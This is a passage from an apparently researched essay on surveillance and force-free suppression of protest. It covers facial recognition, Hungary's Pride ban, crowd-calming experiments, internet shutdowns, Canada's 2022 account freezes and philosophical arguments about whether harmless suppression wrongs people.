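The London ratio of one arrest per 38,600 scans is hard to reconcile with the Metropolitan Police's own figures. The force told Reuters that the technology had helped officers arrest about 2,500 people since the start of 2024. That is nearly 90 a month, or around 350 in four months, which would mean roughly one arrest per 4,900 scans. Two deployments on a single day in May 2026 led to six arrests. The count of 44 arrests may leave out some kinds of arrest, or one of the totals may be wrong. The ratio is unreliable until the difference is explained.

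Even an accurate ratio would give only a rough idea of how many people police check to find one they want, which is relevant to whether the intrusion is proportionate. It would count scans rather than individuals, so a commuter who passes the same camera every morning would be counted each time. It also would not show how serious the offences were or whether the arrests led to convictions.

The number of scans per arrest doesn't measure accuracy either. The Metropolitan Police reported 10 false alerts among more than 3 million scans in the year to September 2025, about one in 300,000. A system with so few false alerts can still need thousands of scans for each arrest because few wanted people walk past. The false alert figure doesn't include wanted people the software missed.

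The ratio has a more basic limitation as evidence about protest, because it counts only people who came and omits anyone who saw the announcement and stayed at home.

### Evidence that surveillance keeps people away

To measure a chilling effect on protest directly, researchers would need to count the people who stayed away because of surveillance. No one can observe them, so studies rely on indirect measures.

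Changes in what people read online offer indirect evidence of whether surveillance deters them. In a natural experiment, the legal scholar Jon Penney compared how often people viewed 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when the first of Edward Snowden's leaks revealed the scale of surveillance by the US National Security Agency. News coverage of the study in 2016 put the drop in views at between 20 and 30 per cent. Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects in the Digital Age* (2026) reports that views of privacy-sensitive content fell in both the short and the long term.

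Penney's study has the great advantage of recording what people did rather than asking them about it. In *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, Penney concludes that the surveillance chilled tens of millions of people or more. The page counts are evidence that reading fell, but they don't identify readers, so any estimate of the number of people affected requires further assumptions. Changes in the news could also explain some of the drop. And readers give up little by avoiding an article, so people who care enough to march may be much harder to deter.

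Survey experiments provide better evidence of cause and effect. Researchers randomly vary what respondents read or how a question is asked, then compare the answers, so differences between the groups are unlikely to come from who is in them. Karpa (2026) ran one in Kazakhstan in November 2023, with 5,025 participants. In *Surveillance Silences the Informed*, a summary of the work, Karpa interprets the results as evidence that surveillance signals a state's capacity for repression and so discourages political speech.

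The reaction may also depend on what people think the surveillance is for. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, used two survey experiments in China, with more than 2,000 respondents in all, to study whether reactions depend on the intrusiveness of the surveillance and on people knowing that the state intends to control them. This matters for the threshold model because a measure that frightens one person can anger another. But both projects measured survey responses, which may not predict whether someone goes to a march.

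*'I started seeing shadows everywhere'* (Stevens, Fussey and Murray, 2023) reports interviews with people in Zimbabwe who had been under state surveillance. The interviewees described losing trust in one another and finding it harder to organise. *The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights* (Murray, Fussey and colleagues, 2023) uses qualitative research from Uganda and Zimbabwe to examine whether fear of the consequences changes what people do, and what that means for their rights.

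The largest recent collection of such accounts is the UN study that Gina Romero, the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of assembly and association, presented in June 2026. She and academics including Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray gathered testimony from 152 activists, human rights defenders and journalists in 84 states. Some had stopped going to certain assemblies or avoided certain people. Others carried on but used encrypted messages or softer language. *The Quiet Erosion of Collective Action Under Digital Surveillance* (Romero, 2026) reports that activists in nearly every region now assume they are being watched.

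Deterrence can change how people protest without reducing the number who do. For *How do the increasing use of digital and AI-technology impact protests?*, Storbeck, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) observed Extinction Rebellion protests in The Hague and interviewed activists, police and others. Some activists and officers became extremely cautious, while others made a point of being extremely open. When police wore balaclavas to protect their privacy, protesters could find them more threatening. *Information Security in Small-Scale Protests* (2026), a study of opponents of an oil pipeline in Uganda, cites research suggesting that belonging to a group makes activists more visible to the state but also teaches them how to avoid surveillance.

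These interviews are convincing evidence that surveillance changes some people's behaviour, but they can't show how many people it affects. The UN study had 152 participants in 84 states, fewer than two per state on average. They had already been targeted by some form of surveillance, so they probably had more reason to be afraid than an ordinary marcher. But researchers who find interviewees through activist groups or at demonstrations will miss anyone who has given up protesting entirely, so they could underestimate the effect.

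Self-reports can also overstate or understate how much surveillance deters protesters. People can easily tell a pollster that cameras would keep them at home, whether or not it is true, and someone who was busy or had lost interest may prefer to blame surveillance. In an authoritarian state, the most frightened people may not admit their fear, especially to a stranger conducting a survey.

Turnout figures avoid these problems but don't show how many people would have come without the cameras. If 90,000 people march past cameras, perhaps 100,000 would have come without them. Or perhaps 80,000 would have come, and the cameras scared off 10,000 people but made 20,000 others angry enough to join. A stronger study would follow a regular march over many weeks, randomly vary whether police announced facial recognition, and survey a sample of the movement's supporters, including those who stayed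 at home. Without such a study, the evidence supports a chilling effect on some people but doesn't give a reliable estimate of how many protesters a particular camera deters.

### Hungary's Pride ban

On 18 March 2025 Hungary's parliament banned assemblies that broke a 2021 law against showing minors content that "promotes" or portrays homosexuality or gender transition. Police had been able to use facial recognition in criminal investigations since 2015 and for petty offences punishable by jail since 2024. The new legislation extended this power to all petty offences, including attending a banned march. OPB's *Around 100,000 march in Budapest Pride event in defiance of Hungary's ban* (2025) reported that the authorities installed extra cameras in the city centre ahead of Budapest Pride.

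The police banned the march on 19 June. The mayor, Gergely Karácsony, replied that it was a municipal event and that the assembly law didn't apply to it. The march went ahead on 28 June. Hungarian news sites cited by DW (2025) put the crowd at close to 100,000, while the organisers estimated over 350,000, according to PBS's *Tens of thousands march in the first Budapest Pride*. The previous record was 35,000, so even by the lower estimate, nearly three times as many people marched under threat of identification as had ever marched before.

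The ban failed to stop the march, but identification may still have deterred some people. Many marchers came to defend Hungarian democracy as well as LGBTQ+ rights, and for them the ban was a reason to go. The mayor's support gave marchers a legal argument and a prominent person willing to take the risk first. As the crowd grew, each marcher's chance of being fined fell. But people who feared being outed to their families may have stayed at home, and turnout figures don't measure how many did.

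*Hungary* (Wahl, 2025) records that the police then announced they would not start proceedings against participants. Under Hungarian law, police may request facial recognition only after opening formal proceedings, so they could not lawfully use it to fine the marchers. Budapest therefore tested whether the threat of facial recognition would deter protesters, but the public never found out how well the system could have identified them.

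The state was much less lenient towards organisers. In October 2025 an estimated 10,000 people defied another ban to march in the southern city of Pécs. ILGA-Europe's *Hungary Assembly Act Timeline* (2026) records that prosecutors charged both Karácsony and the Pécs organiser, Géza Buzás-Hábel, early in 2026. Police in Pécs had also banned a gathering for World Animal Day because its organiser had close ties to the Pride organisers. The authorities did not need facial recognition to identify any of these people, since organisers have to give the police their names. Prosecuting a few people with low thresholds could do more to prevent the next march than issuing thousands of small fines, and it is far easier to administer.

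Viktor Orbán's government lost the election in April 2026. Nine days later, on 21 April, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the 2021 law discriminated against gay and transgender people and violated their rights to private life and free expression. Zsiros reports in *EU Court rules Orbán's anti LGBTQ+ law breaches core values* that all 27 judges took part. The case did not cover the assembly ban or the facial recognition rules that parliament had added to the law. Human Rights Watch (2026) called on the new government to repeal the law and drop the charges against Pride organisers. Robson (2026) reports in *Hungary votes to scrap key Orbán-era anti-LGBTQ+ measures* that the authorities later dropped the proceedings against the organisers of the 2025 Budapest march.

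When Budapest Pride returned on 27 June 2026, the ban was still law, but the police let the march go ahead and provided security. Szabolcs Hegyi, a legal expert at the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union, suspected that they did so because the government had changed (Czene, 2026, *A rendőrség feltehetőleg a kormányváltás miatt nem tiltotta meg a Budapest Pride-ot*). Queership's *From the Field* (2026), a note by researchers who attended, puts turnout at nearly 50,000 in an extreme heatwave. That is about half the lowest estimate for 2025, although marchers now had much less to fear. The heat may explain part of the fall, but the comparison suggests that the ban brought out many people in 2025 who would not otherwise have marched.

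On 13 October 2026 parliament voted 139 to 51 to remove the restrictions on "portrayal" and "promotion" from the 2021 law (Wells, 2026, *Hungary votes to scrap anti-LGBTQ+ restrictions introduced under Viktor Orbán*). The assembly ban depends on those restrictions, so it probably now prohibits little. The power to use facial recognition for any petty offence is in separate legislation that doesn't depend on them, and reports of the October vote mention no change to it. In June six Hungarian organisations had asked the government to restore the earlier limits and then consult the public on how serious an offence should be before police may use facial recognition (HVG, 2026, *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő*).

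## Calming, distracting or cutting off a crowd

A government can also shrink a crowd without threatening anyone in it. In the hypothetical march, it could play slow music in the square, fill the march's hashtag with football news, spread word that most people have gone home, or cut off phone service. These forms of behavioural dampening act respectively on people's surroundings, what they pay attention to, what they expect others to do, and how they coordinate.

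Identifying protesters works by making them fear the consequences. Someone who goes home because the square feels dull or a friend can't be reached may not be afraid, and may not know that the state had any part in it. There is little evidence for several of these methods that they work, but whether they work is a separate question from whether calming people in this way wrongs them.

### Light, scent and sound

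The best-known attempt to calm people through their surroundings took place in Stratumseind, a 300-metre street of bars in Eindhoven, the Netherlands. Security Delta's *Stratumseind* reports that about 15,000 people aged 14 to 30 visit the street every weekend and that it has about 800 security incidents a year. That is roughly one incident per 1,000 visits.

Philips fitted the 25 lamps on Stratumseind, a party street in Eindhoven, with coloured bulbs that researchers could control, according to Stuff's *This party street in The Netherlands is turning nights out into a live light experiment*. Eindhoven University of Technology's *De-escalate* project aimed to defuse aggression with changing light, both on the street and in a psychiatric care facility. At the launch, the university and Philips expected the number of riots and incidents to fall considerably, according to Eindhoven News' *Anti-aggression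 lighting tested on Stratumseind*.

The results were much more modest. Indre Kalinauskaite, a doctoral researcher, spent several nights a week in the street during two six-month periods. *Atmospheric lighting for Stratumseind*, an article on the university's news site, Cursor, explains that visitor questionnaires and records of specific behaviours did not capture the atmosphere. A fixed list of subjective questions, which observers answered on the spot, worked better. Their answers were consistent and correctly predicted when most trouble occurred, around one in the morning. In a follow-up experiment, slightly warmer light improved the atmosphere as observers rated it. Kalinauskaite conceded that this evidence was not conclusive. The observers could also see the colour of the light, which may have influenced their ratings.

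Even if the lights improved the atmosphere, the published results don't show that they reduced violence. A reduction would be hard to detect. At 800 incidents a year, a six-month period has about 400. If incidents occur independently, the difference between two such periods has a standard deviation of about √(400 + 400), or 28. The lights would have to prevent about 55 incidents, or 14 per cent, for the fall to stand out clearly from chance, even if policing, weather and visitor numbers stayed the same.

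Antal Haans, who was responsible for the lighting research, described a related difficulty in Cursor's *Light psychology in the wild*. Laboratory studies of aggression can be unrealistic, for example when they measure how hard someone hits a punching bag, but too much happens on a real street for researchers to trace behaviour to one cause.

Researchers also tried scent. *City Lab Eindhoven*, by CLICKNL, a Dutch innovation network for the creative industries, reports that researchers concluded from some of the scent and light experiments that the intervention did not work, but it gives no figures. Less subtle changes may have more effect. The same project built a raised terrace that stops young people from standing there, and the terrace's more expensive drinks keep some customers away.

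High-pitched devices such as the Mosquito, which emits a tone of around 17 kilohertz, irritate teenagers until they leave. This makes them closer to a weak acoustic weapon than to a calming light. Shops and councils have used them for years, and in 2010 the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly called for a ban on them in public places. A group that leaves one doorway may gather at another, so its leaving is poor evidence that the device has reduced trouble.

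The evidence on music has the same problem. After London Underground began playing classical music at Elm Park station in 2003, it reported that robberies fell by a third and assaults on staff by a quarter within 18 months. But a before-and-after comparison at one station can't separate the effect of the music from everything else that changed, or show whether offenders went elsewhere.

Protesters are harder to move than people loitering outside a station, because they usually have a reason to be where they are. In February 2022 Trevor Mallard, the speaker of New Zealand's parliament, turned the lawn sprinklers on people camping outside the building to oppose vaccine mandates. He also had loudspeakers play Barry Manilow, the "Macarena" and vaccination adverts. The protesters dug drains, sang along to the music and stayed until police cleared the camp by force more than two weeks later.

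### Steering people who are willing to move

Engineers have had more success at changing how crowds walk than at changing how they feel. *Fundamental elements in the development of effective crowd control strategies* (Feliciani, Yanagisawa and Nishinari, 2025) reviews four studies. In one, volunteers walked in single file around a circuit, first normally and then in time with a metronome set to 70 beats a minute, well below the usual 100 or so steps a minute.

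| Condition | People per metre | Flow (people per second) | Walking speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sound | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.87 m/s |
| 70 beats a minute | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.60 m/s |
| No sound | 1.86 | 0.15 | 0.08 m/s |
| 70 beats a minute | 1.86 | 0.32 | 0.17 m/s |

The beat slowed people down when they had room but more than doubled their speed when they were packed together. The researchers think it kept everyone stepping at a steady rate, so each person could predict when the one in front would move.

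Those volunteers had agreed to follow the beat. Feliciani and colleagues note that real crowds almost never comply completely, and they used a simulation to test how much that matters. Simulated pedestrians walked around a two-lane loop, and guidance at two points told them when to change lanes. Good guidance worked better when more people obeyed. When the two points didn't share information, they sent people back and forth between lanes, and the crowd moved faster if people ignored them.

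In a similar experiment with real people, the best flow, 0.85 people a second, came from showing walkers the speed of each lane and letting them choose. Requiring them to take the faster lane reduced the flow to 0.77. People found human guides more comfortable than screens, even when they had to obey the guides.

The fourth study used a rotating light to steer soldier crabs around a track. The light had little effect on a small swarm. It worked better as the swarm grew and the crabs influenced one another, but stopped helping once the crabs were so dense that they organised themselves.

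These methods could help the crew of an acoustic device empty a square safely once people want to leave. They would help a government much less in dispersing people who want to stay, because someone who ignores an order to disperse has no reason to walk in time with a metronome. According to Feliciani and colleagues, automatic crowd control is still being developed, mostly to guide people in emergencies.

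### Flooding people's attention

A government can change what people see online without anyone's cooperation. The classic study is *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction, Not Engaged Argument* (2017), by the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts. They used leaked emails from the propaganda office of one district in southern China to test the common assumption that the "50-cent army", named after the fee its members supposedly earned per post, argued with the government's critics. The emails contained nearly 44,000 posts written on the office's behalf in 2013 and 2014, and most of the writers worked for government agencies.

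The posts rarely argued. About four-fifths were cheerleading, such as praise for the country, its martyrs or the local economy. They came in bursts, including one after deadly riots in Xinjiang in 2013. King, Pan and Roberts concluded that the aim was to change the subject when people might otherwise have organised. Large numbers of cheerful posts about something else push criticism down the page without drawing attention to it the way a rebuttal would.

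The researchers estimated that the government fabricated about 448 million posts a year across China, roughly one in every 178 on social media. So few posts would hardly be noticeable if they were spread evenly, which is why the timing matters. The national figure is extrapolated from one district, so it is much less certain than the finding about what the posts said. The researchers inferred the posts' purpose from their content and timing. They did not measure whether the posts distracted readers or stopped anyone from protesting.

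AI can now write such posts and run the accounts that publish them. Several cases from 2025 and 2026 give an idea of how governments use it against activists. The strongest evidence of harassment comes from OpenAI, which reported in February 2026 that someone linked to Chinese law enforcement had used ChatGPT to edit reports on a campaign against the government's critics. The reports described operators posing as American immigration officials to warn a dissident in the United States. OpenAI matched some of the activity to real posts online, which is good evidence that the campaign existed but doesn't establish how much of the harassment AI wrote.

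American police have bought AI personas to gather information, not to talk anyone out of protesting. The news site 404 Media reported in April 2025 that the company Massive Blue was selling police a tool, Overwatch, whose invented characters talk to suspects online. One sample character was a "radicalized" protester. Pinal County in Arizona agreed to pay $360,000 for the tool, which had led to no known arrests by the summer of 2024. The contract documents the purchase, but the claim that the personas can win activists' trust comes from the company's sales material.

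The claims about GoLaxy, a Chinese company, are harder to assess. In 2025 researchers at Vanderbilt University described internal documents about a system that profiles individuals and tailors AI-written messages to them. The researchers said the company had worked to counter opposition to Hong Kong's national security law. GoLaxy denied running such operations. Companies have a reason to exaggerate in documents meant to win government contracts. None of these cases includes a measurement of whether fewer people protested.

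### Changing what people expect others to do

In Granovetter's threshold model, a rumour that nobody is coming can stop a protest as effectively as a fine. Fake accounts could post that a march has been cancelled, that it has turned violent or that the square is already half empty.

But a field experiment in Hong Kong found the opposite reaction. Before the annual pro-democracy march of 1 July 2016, the economists Davide Cantoni, David Yang, Noam Yuchtman and Jane Zhang asked university students how many of their fellow students they expected to attend, then told some of them how many planned to go. *Protests as Strategic Games* (2019) reports that, among the students who were told, those who had guessed too low became less likely to go themselves, while those who had guessed too high became more likely to.

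One explanation is that these students felt needed only when turnout was low. The 1 July march was an established event with fairly low risks, so nobody had to worry about being the only person there. Safety in numbers probably matters more when the first few people in a square can expect arrest. A government that spreads false rumours of a low turnout could therefore stop a dangerous protest from starting but increase turnout at a safe one.

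### How a government switches off the network

A government usually cuts off a crowd by ordering phone and internet companies to restrict service. Companies can turn off mobile data at the masts in one district while leaving voice calls on. For a national blackout, they can stop announcing their addresses to the rest of the internet, so traffic from abroad has no route in. They can also block particular apps.

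Throttling slows a connection without cutting it. A 100-megabyte video takes 40 seconds to upload at 20 megabits per second, but almost three and a half hours at 64 kilobits per second. A short text message still arrives almost at once. Protesters can therefore tell each other where to meet but can't show the outside world what the police are doing. Many will blame the slow connection on an overloaded mast.

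*Rising repression meets global resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026), a report for the digital rights group Access Now and its coalition, counted at least 313 internet shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024. Armed conflict was the most common trigger, with 125. Protests accounted for 64, in 19 countries, and the authorities publicly acknowledged a shutdown in only 33 per cent of cases. Governments have also begun to target satellite internet, which people use to get around blackouts. The researchers recorded 14 such shutdowns in 2025, up from four in 2024.

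These totals don't measure how many people lost their connection, or for how long. Internet Society's *Internet Shutdowns*, a log of individual cases, includes both a cut of almost seven days in a single Indian district and a nationwide shutdown during Tanzania's election in October 2025. The UN Human Rights Council condemned such deliberate disruption in 2016, according to Internet Society's (2026) review of shutdowns since 2019.

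In January 2026, Iran responded to mass protests with one of its most comprehensive and prolonged blackouts. Rosson and Anthonio report that by 12 February a US-based rights group had confirmed that 7,002 people had been killed and was still examining over 11,730 further cases. The shutdown injured no one directly, but it helped hide the killing, so this was not suppression without force. People also had good reason to fear being shot, so no one can attribute any later fall in protest to the shutdown.

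### Do shutdowns reduce protest?

A shutdown makes it harder to organise a march, but it also makes everyone aware that something serious is happening. People following events on their phones may go outside to find out more, and people with no interest in the protest may be angry that they can't work or reach their families.

Egypt cut off the internet and mobile phones on 28 January 2011, during the uprising against President Hosni Mubarak. Navid Hassanpour's *Media Disruption and Revolutionary Unrest* (2014) found that protests then spread to more parts of Cairo. People who could no longer arrange to meet in one central square gathered closer to home, which stretched police resources. But organisers had already called a major protest for that day, a Friday, so some of the spread might have happened anyway.

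Jan Rydzak compared many more cases in *Of Blackouts and Bandhs* (2019), using daily data on protests and shutdowns in India in 2016. Violent protest tended to escalate as a shutdown went on. The effects on peaceful protest were inconsistent, and shutdowns did not reliably reduce protest over several days. Rydzak argues that peaceful marches need more coordination than riots, so cutting communications hinders them more.

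Governments tend to shut down networks when they expect trouble, so more protest after a shutdown doesn't prove that the shutdown caused it. The same bias could hide a deterrent effect, if the protest would have been larger with the network on. Even so, the evidence gives little support to officials who say that shutdowns keep the peace. A government that mainly wants to keep pictures of a crackdown off the internet may still consider a shutdown successful.

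### Canada freezes protesters' accounts

In 2022 Canada cut protesters off from their money. On 28 January a convoy of hundreds of vehicles reached Ottawa to oppose Covid-19 rules, including a vaccination requirement for truck drivers crossing the US border. Trucks blocked the city centre, and the horns and exhaust fumes made life intolerable for many residents. Other protesters blockaded border crossings. The Federal Court of Appeal described these events in *Attorney General of Canada v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026).

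On 14 February the government invoked the Emergencies Act for the first time. Regulations issued the next day banned taking part in any assembly that could reasonably be expected to lead to a breach of the peace, for example by seriously disrupting traffic or trade. They also banned travelling to join such an assembly or providing property to support it. The appeal court pointed out that this covered someone who brought food or water to a peaceful protester.

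A separate economic order required banks, insurers, crowdfunding platforms and others to stop dealing with any "designated person", meaning anyone who was directly or indirectly doing what the regulations banned. A freeze did not need a judge's approval. Account holders still owned their money but could no longer withdraw it, pay bills with it or use a credit card.

That May, Isabelle Jacques, a senior finance official, told Parliament's Special Joint Committee on the Declaration of Emergency that the main goal was to stop the funding of illegal activities, and the second was to dissuade people from taking part in them (*Evidence*, 2022). Banks had to restore services once a person stopped taking part. A freeze therefore put pressure on people to leave in a way that a fine does not, because a frozen account becomes more of a problem every day, while a fine stays the same however long a protester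 remains.

It was unclear who was responsible for each decision. Jacques told the committee that the banks, not the government, had frozen the accounts. The banks acted mostly on names from the RCMP, the federal police, but they also had to search continuously for designated persons among their own customers. Nobody told them how to do this, though according to the RCMP's meeting notes, the police advised them to "leverage the news".

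The RCMP passed on information about 57 people and entities, and banks temporarily froze about 257 accounts as a result. Jacques gave a total of about 280 frozen financial products, worth about C$8 million. The two totals are compatible, since hers included credit cards and lines of credit, and some banks also acted on their own information. Banks began unfreezing accounts on 21 February and had finished by the 24th, the day after the government ended the emergency.

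The order also required crowdfunding platforms and payment companies that held a designated person's property to register with FINTRAC, the financial intelligence agency, according to the text published by the Department of Justice Canada. FINTRAC registered none of them, because registration normally takes about 30 days and the order lasted little more than a week.

It is hard to tell how much the freezes helped to end the protests. Police had reopened the Ambassador Bridge, Canada's busiest border crossing, on 13 February, before the order was made, and several other crossings reopened by the 15th. In Ottawa, protesters started to leave after the freezes began, but police also arrested 196 people and removed 115 vehicles from 17 to 21 February. The freezes may have persuaded some people to go before the police reached them, but the two measures came too close together to separate their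 effects.

### The inquiry and the courts

The Emergencies Act requires a public inquiry after every use. The judge who led this one, Paul Rouleau, concluded in February 2023 that the government had met the Act's very high threshold, according to the Public Order Emergency Commission. But he found that the financial measures affected people beyond the protest leaders and major supporters the government meant to target. The Canadian Press' *Inquiry into Emergencies Act rules measures applied under law were mostly justified* (2023) reported testimony that some people with frozen joint accounts had struggled to pay for prescriptions. Rouleau thought there should have been humanitarian exceptions.

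In January 2024 Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court reached the opposite conclusion, ruling that the government had lacked the legal grounds to declare the emergency. JURIST (2024) reported that he also held that the government had violated the rights of people whose accounts the banks froze. Section 8 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects people from unreasonable search or seizure, and Mosley reasoned that most people would regard an account they can't use as seized.

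The government appealed and lost in January 2026. The appeal court's summary, *2026 FCA 6* (2026), states that declaring the emergency was unreasonable and exceeded the government's legal authority. It adds that the regulations violated freedom of expression because they criminalized protesters who were not breaching the peace.

But the appeal judges disagreed with Mosley about the freeze. They held that section 8 of the Charter protects privacy, not the enjoyment of property. Because the freeze alone did not reveal anyone's financial information, they found that it was neither a search nor a seizure.

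The order broke section 8 by making banks give customers' financial information to the police or the intelligence service. The Federal Court of Appeal found that the order had "effectively deputized" the banks. Banks needed only a "reason to believe" that a customer was a designated person, with no warrant and no advance notice. Customers had no procedure for challenging the designation or the disclosure. Under this ruling, a protester who couldn't buy groceries because their account was frozen had a valid section 8 complaint about the bank's disclosure to the police, but not about the freeze.

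The freeze was still unlawful because the order depended on an emergency the government had no power to declare. But in a validly declared emergency, a similar freeze without the information-sharing might survive a challenge under section 8. The judges also did not decide whether freezing property without due process breaks the Canadian Bill of Rights, an older statute. Edward Cornell and Vincent Gircys, the two men in the case who had lost access to their accounts, had not raised the point, and the parties who did were not entitled to a ruling on it.

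On 22 October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the government's appeal and cross-appeals by two civil liberties groups, according to its docket in *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026). Written arguments are due to continue until May 2027, and the court has not yet set a hearing date. The government accuses the lower courts of "second-guessing with the benefit of 20/20 hindsight", according to The Canadian Press' *Lower courts' reasoning 'neuters' Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court* (2026). Cornell and others have also sued the government and several banks for C$2.2 million each, according to the Western Standard, a Canadian news site.

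### What exists and what remains speculative

Governments already use network shutdowns and floods of fabricated posts on a national scale. They also routinely freeze accounts to fight crime and terrorism, though Canada's use of freezes against a protest was brief and small. Deterrent music and high-pitched tones are ordinary products, used mostly on teenagers and people sleeping rough. Calming light, scent and automatic crowd guidance are still being tested. Police and propagandists use AI personas, but outsiders don't know how widely.

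Calming chemicals have a worse record. In October 2002 Russian forces pumped an aerosol of powerful opioids into a Moscow theatre where Chechen militants were holding more than 800 people hostage. Around 130 hostages died, nearly all from the drug. As with a sound beam, people in different places received very different doses, and a dose that sedates one person can stop another from breathing. In 2021 the member states of the Chemical Weapons Convention decided that police use of such aerosols was inconsistent with the treaty.

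Changing a crowd's mood by acting directly on people's brains is still speculative. Doctors can treat depression with magnetic pulses, but they have to hold the coil that produces them against the patient's head, because the magnetic field weakens rapidly with distance. No one has publicly demonstrated a device that could do the same to people across a square.

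## Whether suppression without injury wrongs anyone

In the hypothetical march, the baton charge puts forty people in hospital, while the piercing tone, the text message and the network shutdown put nobody there. Someone defending those quieter methods could argue like this:

1. Rights protect people only from harm.
2. Force-free suppression does no harm.
3. Therefore force-free suppression violates nobody's rights.

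The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Both depend on the word "harm", which is easy to confuse with injury and wrong. An injury is damage to the body, such as a broken finger. Harm is anything that makes someone's life go worse, whether or not it injures them. To wrong someone is to breach a duty to them.

Harming someone is different from wronging them. When a factory closes, people nearby lose the chance of a job there, which harms them even if the owner had every right to close it. *What Does It Take to Trespass on a Person's Body?* (Douglas, 2025) describes the opposite case, in which a doctor secretly injects someone with an effective vaccine that has no side effects. The patient is no worse off, but the doctor has still infringed their right against interference with their body.

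### The intruder who takes a nap

The best-known example of a harmless wrong comes from Arthur Ripstein's *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006). Someone slips into a stranger's home, naps in the bed and leaves. The owner never finds out, and the visit has no other effects. Ripstein thinks the intruder still wrongs the owner, who has the right to decide who uses the bed. The idea draws on John Stuart Mill's remark that each individual is "sovereign" over their own body and mind.

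Ripstein used the example against the harm principle, the view that the state may coerce people only to prevent harm to others. In *Harm Principles*, the legal philosopher James Edwards defends a version of that principle by looking at the effects of a law rather than of each act. If the law allowed harmless trespass, more people would try it, and some would wrongly think the house was empty. Owners would spend more on locks or enjoy their homes less. A ban could therefore prevent harm even though this nap did none.

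This reply concerns only what a state may make a crime, and James Edwards accepts that the intruder wronged the owner. Tadros (2011) argues that any sound principle for criminal law needs both harm and interference with sovereignty, partly because sovereignty alone gives too little protection to people who lack the capacity for it. If a sound beam damages a toddler's hearing, the complaint is about the damage rather than the toddler's authority to decide.

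So even philosophers who give harm a central place can accept that some wrongs do no harm. A defender of the premise about rights could still point out that the intruder uses the owner's bed, whereas the marchers don't own the square and a government that spreads a rumour uses no one's property. Because of this difference, the nap alone can't prove that the rumour wrongs anyone. But people can have a right to decide something without owning anything. A marcher who is lawfully in a public square, for example, has a right to decide whether to stay.

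Another defence is that rights exist to prevent harm in general, even though they cover some harmless acts. The right against trespass would then cover the nap because trespass often does harm. This is plausible, but it weakens the three-step argument, because the defender would have to show that a general practice of secretly calming crowds does no harm, not just that one crowd went home unharmed.

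A defender could also widen the meaning of harm. The philosopher Joel Feinberg thought that even an unnoticed trespass damages the owner's interests. This view supports the premise about rights but weakens the premise about harm, because if a trespasser's unnoticed nap can harm the owner, then nudging protesters to go home without their noticing can probably harm them too.

### What people lose when they go home

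Whether someone is worse off depends on what we compare their position with. James Edwards sets out three possible baselines, which give different answers about a marcher who goes home after the text message. Suppose the police would otherwise have hit her with batons.

| Baseline | Is the marcher worse off? |
|---|---|
| Her position just before the text | Yes, she was protesting and now she isn't |
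| What would have happened without the text | No, she has avoided a beating |
| The position she had a right to be in | Yes, unless the police had a good enough reason to clear the square |

The premise that force-free suppression does no harm is most plausible when suppression is compared with what would have happened otherwise, but that baseline has odd results. James Edwards imagines a doctor who maliciously prolongs a patient's fever, when a colleague would otherwise have poisoned the patient. By this measure, the doctor has done no harm. A government could likewise make any threatening text message count as harmless by keeping a baton squad ready to use instead.

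The marcher's most obvious loss is the chance to speak. On one fairly strict view of harm, something harms people only if it worsens their prospects in life, usually by taking away valuable opportunities or the ability to use them. An airport search or a wait in a queue is normally harmless on this view. Missing one afternoon's protest could be just as trivial if everyone can come back next Saturday, but not if parliament votes on the law on Monday. Posting her opinion online wouldn't make up for the loss, because she wouldn't be expressing it alongside 10,000 other people, a short walk from the politicians she wants to influence.

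Fear is unpleasant, but on the strict view it counts as harm only through its effects, which can be considerable. James Edwards notes that when a state makes something a crime, some people also avoid lawful activities connected with it, in case those lead to prosecution. Their lives may go worse even if nobody charges them. A foreign student who receives the text and then stops going to a political reading group as well as to marches has suffered this kind of harm.

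People might also lose their standing as equal citizens. The philosopher Niko Kolodny holds that everyone has a claim against being in a position of inferiority to someone else. According to Philip Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* (2026), Kolodny thinks this can happen when others have more power or are held in higher regard for no good reason. If police text threats to people at opposition marches but never at pro-government ones, opposition supporters could complain of such inferiority. For Kolodny, though, inferiority exists only if people register it in some way, for instance by submitting to the stronger side, so a calming scent that nobody noticed would not create it.

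### Power that a government may never use

Pettit's own theory applies even when people notice nothing. Under this theory, one agent interferes with another's choice by removing an option, replacing it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Adding a penalty counts as replacing the option, since marching and marching with a €500 fine are different options. An agent that can interfere with someone's choices more or less at will dominates that person, even if it never interferes.

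The standard example is a slave with a kindly master, who leaves the slave alone only because he chooses to and could change his mind tomorrow. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* (2003), Pettit writes that people in such a position are unfree "even before any actual interference occurs". Free people can look others in the eye without a good reason to fear or defer to them. Similarly, a minister who can cut off the phones in a square with one unrecorded call dominates the people who protest there, even on days when the phones work, and they may not find out for years, if ever.

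On this theory, a government can have power over people without dominating them. The more recent *Republicanism* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two accounts of what prevents domination. On the procedural account, effective rules known to everyone concerned must reliably control the power. On the democratic account, the people subject to the power must control it themselves, as when someone gives a friend the key to the drinks cupboard and tells the friend to return it only on a day's notice. A minister who needs a judge's approval to cut the network, and must publish the order, dominates protesters much less than one who faces neither requirement.

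Some critics think that domination is only an obscure name for the risk of interference. On this view, the minister's power matters only as far as someone is likely to use it. Republicans reply that a slave who becomes better at pleasing the master faces less risk but is no freer. Yet domination can't be the whole complaint. Few people would want to live in a state that regulated every detail of life, even by clear and public rules. A network shutdown could fully comply with such rules and still prevent a protest that should have gone ahead.

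The three-step argument therefore works only if "harm" changes meaning between its premises. If "harm" means injury, most force-free suppression does none, but people obviously have rights against other things too. If it also includes lost opportunities, fear that restricts people's lives, or subjection to unchecked power, the premise about rights becomes more plausible, but force-free suppression can then do harm.

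### Five ways to influence a crowd

That doesn't make every attempt to send people home wrong. Governments can influence a crowd in several ways, and some leave people freer than others to decide whether to stay.

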